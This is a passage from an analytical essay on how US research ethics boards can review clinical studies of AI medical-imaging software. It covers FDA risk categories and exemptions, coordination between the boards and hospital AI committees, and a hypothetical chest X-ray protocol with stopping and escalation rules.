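Under the abbreviated rules, the sponsor must explain to the board why the risk is not significant. If the board agrees and approves the study, the law treats the device as if it had an approved IDE. The sponsor must still monitor the study, keep records, obtain consent and refrain from promoting the device. Since 2024, FDA rules have allowed a board to waive consent in some minimal-risk studies. The board in effect decides for the regulator whether the risk is significant, although the FDA can overrule it.

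*Guidance for Deploying Medical Image-based Software*, an undated draft from Mass General Brigham, a large Boston hospital group, lists four kinds of significant-risk device: implants, devices that support or sustain life, devices of substantial importance in diagnosis or treatment, and any others that could seriously endanger a participant. The first three count only if they too could cause serious harm. Most software that reads X-rays would fall under the third, so whether it counts as significant-risk depends on how much harm an error could do.

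The hospital group tells researchers to consider the seriousness of the disease, the level of automation and the degree of human oversight. How a study divides decisions between software and clinicians can therefore change its legal status. A program that drafts reports for a radiologist might pose no significant risk, while the same program issuing reports without a radiologist might need the FDA's approval. This distinction makes sense if the radiologist actually catches errors. It also gives researchers a reason to promise more oversight than they will provide, and the board is best placed to check whether they provide it.

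The exemption for diagnostic devices raises a similar problem. Under the exemption, nobody may use the device for diagnosis "without confirmation of the diagnosis by another, medically established diagnostic product or procedure". Eto gives the example of a program that predicts pregnancy one week after conception. A urine test can confirm a pregnancy later, but none works that early, so the program would not qualify.

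A silent trial clearly meets the condition, because the hospital makes every diagnosis in the usual way. Institutions disagree about whether a study still qualifies once a radiologist can see the output. Mass General Brigham's draft suggests that it could if the hospital reminds radiologists to use their own judgement and lets them ignore the software. Eto's slides are stricter, removing the exemption once the output enters the patient's record and requiring that the output not influence care before an established method has settled the diagnosis.

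Eto's version fits the purpose of the rule better. A radiologist who has already seen a wrong suggestion is a poor source of confirmation, as the mammogram experiment showed, and a reminder to think independently would probably not help much. But the slides also describe the confirming method as "FDA-approved", a condition that is not in the regulation. If FDA approval were required, a radiologist's own reading might never count as confirmation, even though hospitals have relied on such readings for over a century.

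A reasonable middle position is that a radiologist confirms the diagnosis by recording a finding before seeing the machine output. If the radiologist sees the output first, the board should not treat the study as exempt and should decide whether the risk is significant.

### Whether boards are up to the task

In *Governing AI-driven health research* (2021), Friesen, Douglas-Jones, Marks and colleagues asked whether IRBs are equipped to oversee health research with AI, and concluded that the boards need to adapt. A common worry is that boards lack expertise. Makridis and colleagues write that many have the structure to review such research but lack members who understand the technology.

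The department's form was meant to help with this. During its trial run, a company proposed to test a blood test for lung cancer, and both the company and the project had "AI" in their names. The board used the form's questions to ask what the AI did. After several rounds of letters, the board learned that the company had no AI, and the company withdrew the study from that site. Without the questions, the board might have missed this. But the evidence for the form is mostly favourable comments from reviewers, including some at a Kansas City hospital that had used it on four studies, and nobody compared decisions made with and without it.

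Boards can also consult an expert when a study needs one. *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026), a set of slides by a radiology researcher who reviews studies at Emory University, proposes that an AI problem concerns the board only if it affects participants and could change what the board requires. Errors in a fixed program that measures brain tumours on old scans are mainly a scientific matter if nobody uses the results in care. But a chatbot that gives patients unscripted advice about a cancer diagnosis could injure them if it makes errors. Huang recommends that an expert review the chatbot, and any software that influences diagnosis, treatment or eligibility, and advise the board, which still makes the decision. The slides don't represent Emory's official policy.

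This is a sensible use of scarce experts. A board does not need to know how a neural network works to ask who will read the smoker's film and when. In *Empowering IRBs to Review Explainability Tools in Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research*, Eto argues that boards are better suited to questions about data than about algorithms, and recommends adding an expert in AI and data to the membership. Nurses and radiographers would be useful members too, since they know whether staff can carry out a promised check on a busy afternoon.

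The rule against considering long-range effects is harder to answer. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, argue that AI moves risk from the people in a study to the larger populations its decisions later affect. Under the regulation, a board may not consider those later effects. The rule is also lopsided, because a board may count the importance of the knowledge as a reason to approve a study but may not count the harm that could come from applying that knowledge.

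Boards can still act on risks within the study. If the software misses more tumours in Black participants, the board can require the researchers to measure the difference and stop if it is large. The same applies if radiologists lose skill during the trial and read other participants' films less well. But a board can't reject a safe study because hospitals might later use the results to cut radiologists' jobs. This limit is reasonable, because a small committee in one hospital has no special ability to predict the labour market and no mandate to manage it. Somebody should still consider the effect on jobs, and at present that falls to hospital leaders, who stand to save money from the cuts.

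A board's authority over a project also ends with the research. Under Mass General Brigham's draft, once the research on a program is complete, the hospital's clinical leaders can approve it for routine use and may then monitor and improve it without the board, unless they start new research. Suppose a board allowed software to report normal films only if a radiologist read each one within a day. The hospital could drop the radiologist's reading once the study closed, and the board would have no power to object.

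The board can reduce this danger by requiring in the protocol that the software return to its earlier role on the last day of the study. The hospital would then have to make a new decision to give it a larger one. The board can also require researchers to publish how often the second reading caught something, so that a hospital that later removes the reading knows what it is giving up. Relias Media reports that Friesen and her colleagues also want boards to have clear authority over approval and to make their decisions transparently, which would help a hospital committee understand why a limit was there.

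### Reviewing the study with the hospital

The most direct way to address both problems is to involve the hospital AI committee from the start. It will take over the software if the study succeeds, and it can consider staffing, costs and the effect on later patients, which the IRB can't. In *A Novel, Streamlined Approach to the IRB Review of Artificial Intelligence*, Eto, Lifson and Vidal (2025) propose that boards assess risks together with the institution's other committees, using a shared platform and vocabulary. They add that a hospital whose clinicians build their own tools may become the legal manufacturer, which gives it another reason to get involved early.

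In Arizona, researchers may already need both approvals. The University of Arizona's *Information needed when using AI in health research* warns that software used in clinical work at Banner Health, a large hospital group, will probably need review by Banner's AI steering committee as well as the review board. But the university says it has no list of Banner's criteria. A research team could spend months satisfying one committee and then learn that the other objects to the whole plan.

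Review by two committees can also leave gaps. The IRB may assume that the hospital has confirmed there are enough radiologists, while the hospital assumes that the IRB has examined the safety of the plan. The committees can avoid this by approving the same one-page statement of who decides what. If they disagree, the study should follow the stricter version, since neither committee can authorise what the other has refused.

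In Britain, a research ethics committee reviews the study and the national device regulator handles tests of uncertified devices, so the committee does not have to make the decision about significant risk that American boards make. Each participating NHS trust must also confirm that it has the capacity to run the study. This safeguard is useful but may not go far enough, since the hospitals in the trial of X-ray reading order may have lacked the capacity to bring CT scans forward.

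In Britain a person must sign every X-ray report, so an ethics committee there could approve a study of reading order but not one in which software alone signed off normal films. American boards have no such rule and must work out the limit themselves. British committees also lose their authority when a study ends, and they do not normally review ordinary service improvement.

### A protocol for chest X-ray software

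This hypothetical protocol shows how an American board might set the line. A hospital takes 1,000 adult chest X-rays a week, and its radiologists usually report them within two days. Researchers want to test software that would reorder the reading list, draft findings for radiologists, and sign off normal X-rays without a radiologist. The FDA has cleared the software only for reordering the list.

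The hospital has already run a silent trial for 20 weeks. Of 20,000 films, the software classed 4,000 as normal, and an expert panel found something serious in ten of these. That is one in 400, though the true rate could plausibly be between about one in 830 and one in 220. The hospital's radiologists had missed four of those ten.

For each function, the board asks whether an error is reversible, how soon someone would notice it, what evidence exists, whether the decision depends on values, and whether the reviewer has the time and information to disagree.

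**Reordering the list.** Radiologists still read a film that the software puts in the wrong place, so most errors are corrected within days. The exception is an urgent case, such as a collapsed lung, that the software moves down the list. Given the results of the English trial of reading order, the board should expect quicker reports but not necessarily quicker diagnoses. Values matter a little, because moving one film up makes other patients wait longer. Radiologists can open any film out of order, and family doctors can telephone about a patient who worries them.

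The board lets the software set the order of the films, provided that any film that has waited three days goes to the top. The study needs no investigational device exemption (IDE) because it uses the software as the FDA cleared it.

**Drafting findings.** A radiologist can correct a draft before signing it, but an uncorrected mistake could lead to a needless biopsy or leave a tumour untreated for months. The silent trial measured how accurate the drafts were, but not how radiologists would use them. The board limits the drafts to findings because advice about what to do next involves more value judgements than a description of a shadow on the lung.

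The main concern is that if drafts make reporting faster, the hospital may give each radiologist more films, leaving no time to check the drafts. The board therefore requires the hospital to keep radiologists' workloads unchanged during the study. Each radiologist also records a finding before seeing the draft, so that the researchers can later check whether the changes the software prompted were right.

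The drafts fall outside the FDA's clearance. They might be exempt under Mass General Brigham's reading, but the board takes the stricter view because drafts will appear in live reports. It decides that the risk is not significant as long as radiologists record their own findings first.

**Signing off normal films.** If no radiologist looks at the film, a missed tumour could go unnoticed for a year, and by then it may be incurable. The evidence is better than for most such software, but not reassuring. If the software signed off 200 films a week as normal, it would miss something serious in about 26 patients a year. Radiologists would have missed about ten of these anyway, which leaves 16 extra misses. At three minutes a film, the hospital would save about 520 hours of radiologists' time a year, with one extra serious miss for every 33 hours saved.

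Whether that is acceptable depends on values. In a hospital where patients wait two months for a report, saving 520 hours might prevent more harm than it causes. Patients here wait two days, so the board finds the risk unreasonable. The family doctor would also receive only the software's output, with no reviewer to disagree with it.

The board offers the researchers a smaller study. The software may send the family doctor a provisional "normal" result, marked as not yet read by a radiologist. A radiologist then reads the film within one working day without seeing the software's result. Errors that might have gone unnoticed for a year are now usually caught within a day. The hospital saves no radiologist time, but most patients get an answer sooner, and the researchers learn how often the software is wrong. Because doctors may act on the result before anyone confirms it, the study is not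 exempt. The board considers the risk significant and sends the researchers to the FDA. Each participant must give consent.

The board also has to say when the study should stop. It chooses to pause the provisional results if radiologists find four or more serious misses in any block of 400 "normal" films. Each block takes two weeks to collect. If the software's true rate of serious misses is one in 400, about one block in 50 would reach that threshold by chance. If the true rate is four times as high, more than half of blocks would reach it, so the board would probably find out within a month.

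The board requires stronger evidence to widen the software's role than to continue the study. It asks for 3,000 consecutive "normal" films without a serious miss, which would take 15 weeks. The present software would almost certainly fail, because at a rate of one miss in 400 it would be expected to miss seven or eight. The researchers will have to improve it, or limit it to patients who are less likely to be ill, before they apply again.

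The IRB and the hospital AI committee both approve the following terms. When the study ends, the software stops all three functions until the hospital committee makes a new decision.

| | Reordering the list | Drafting findings | Sending provisional "normal" results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Software sets the order, and a radiologist reads every film | The radiologist, who records a finding before seeing the draft | Software decides for up to one working day, then a radiologist does |
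| When a case escalates | A doctor marks it urgent, or it has waited three days | The image is poor, or the patient has had lung surgery, so the radiologist gets no draft | The image is poor, or the referral mentions smoking, weight loss or coughing blood, so a radiologist reads it before any result goes out |
| How the hospital logs overrides | The system records each film that a radiologist opens out of order | The system keeps the first finding, the draft and the signed report, and a second radiologist checks a sample of changed and unchanged findings | Two other radiologists judge every disagreement without knowing which answer came from the software |
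| What stops it | A patient comes to serious harm after the software moves a film down | In any month's sample, drafts spoil more correct findings than they repair wrong ones | Four serious misses in a block of 400, or radiologists fall behind the one-day limit |
| What widens the software's role | Urgent films get faster reports and no film waits longer than three days, so the hospital committee may consider routine use | Drafts repair at least twice as many findings as they spoil over six months, so researchers may apply to show the draft first | No serious miss in 3,000 consecutive films, followed by new approval from the IRB, the FDA and the hospital committee |
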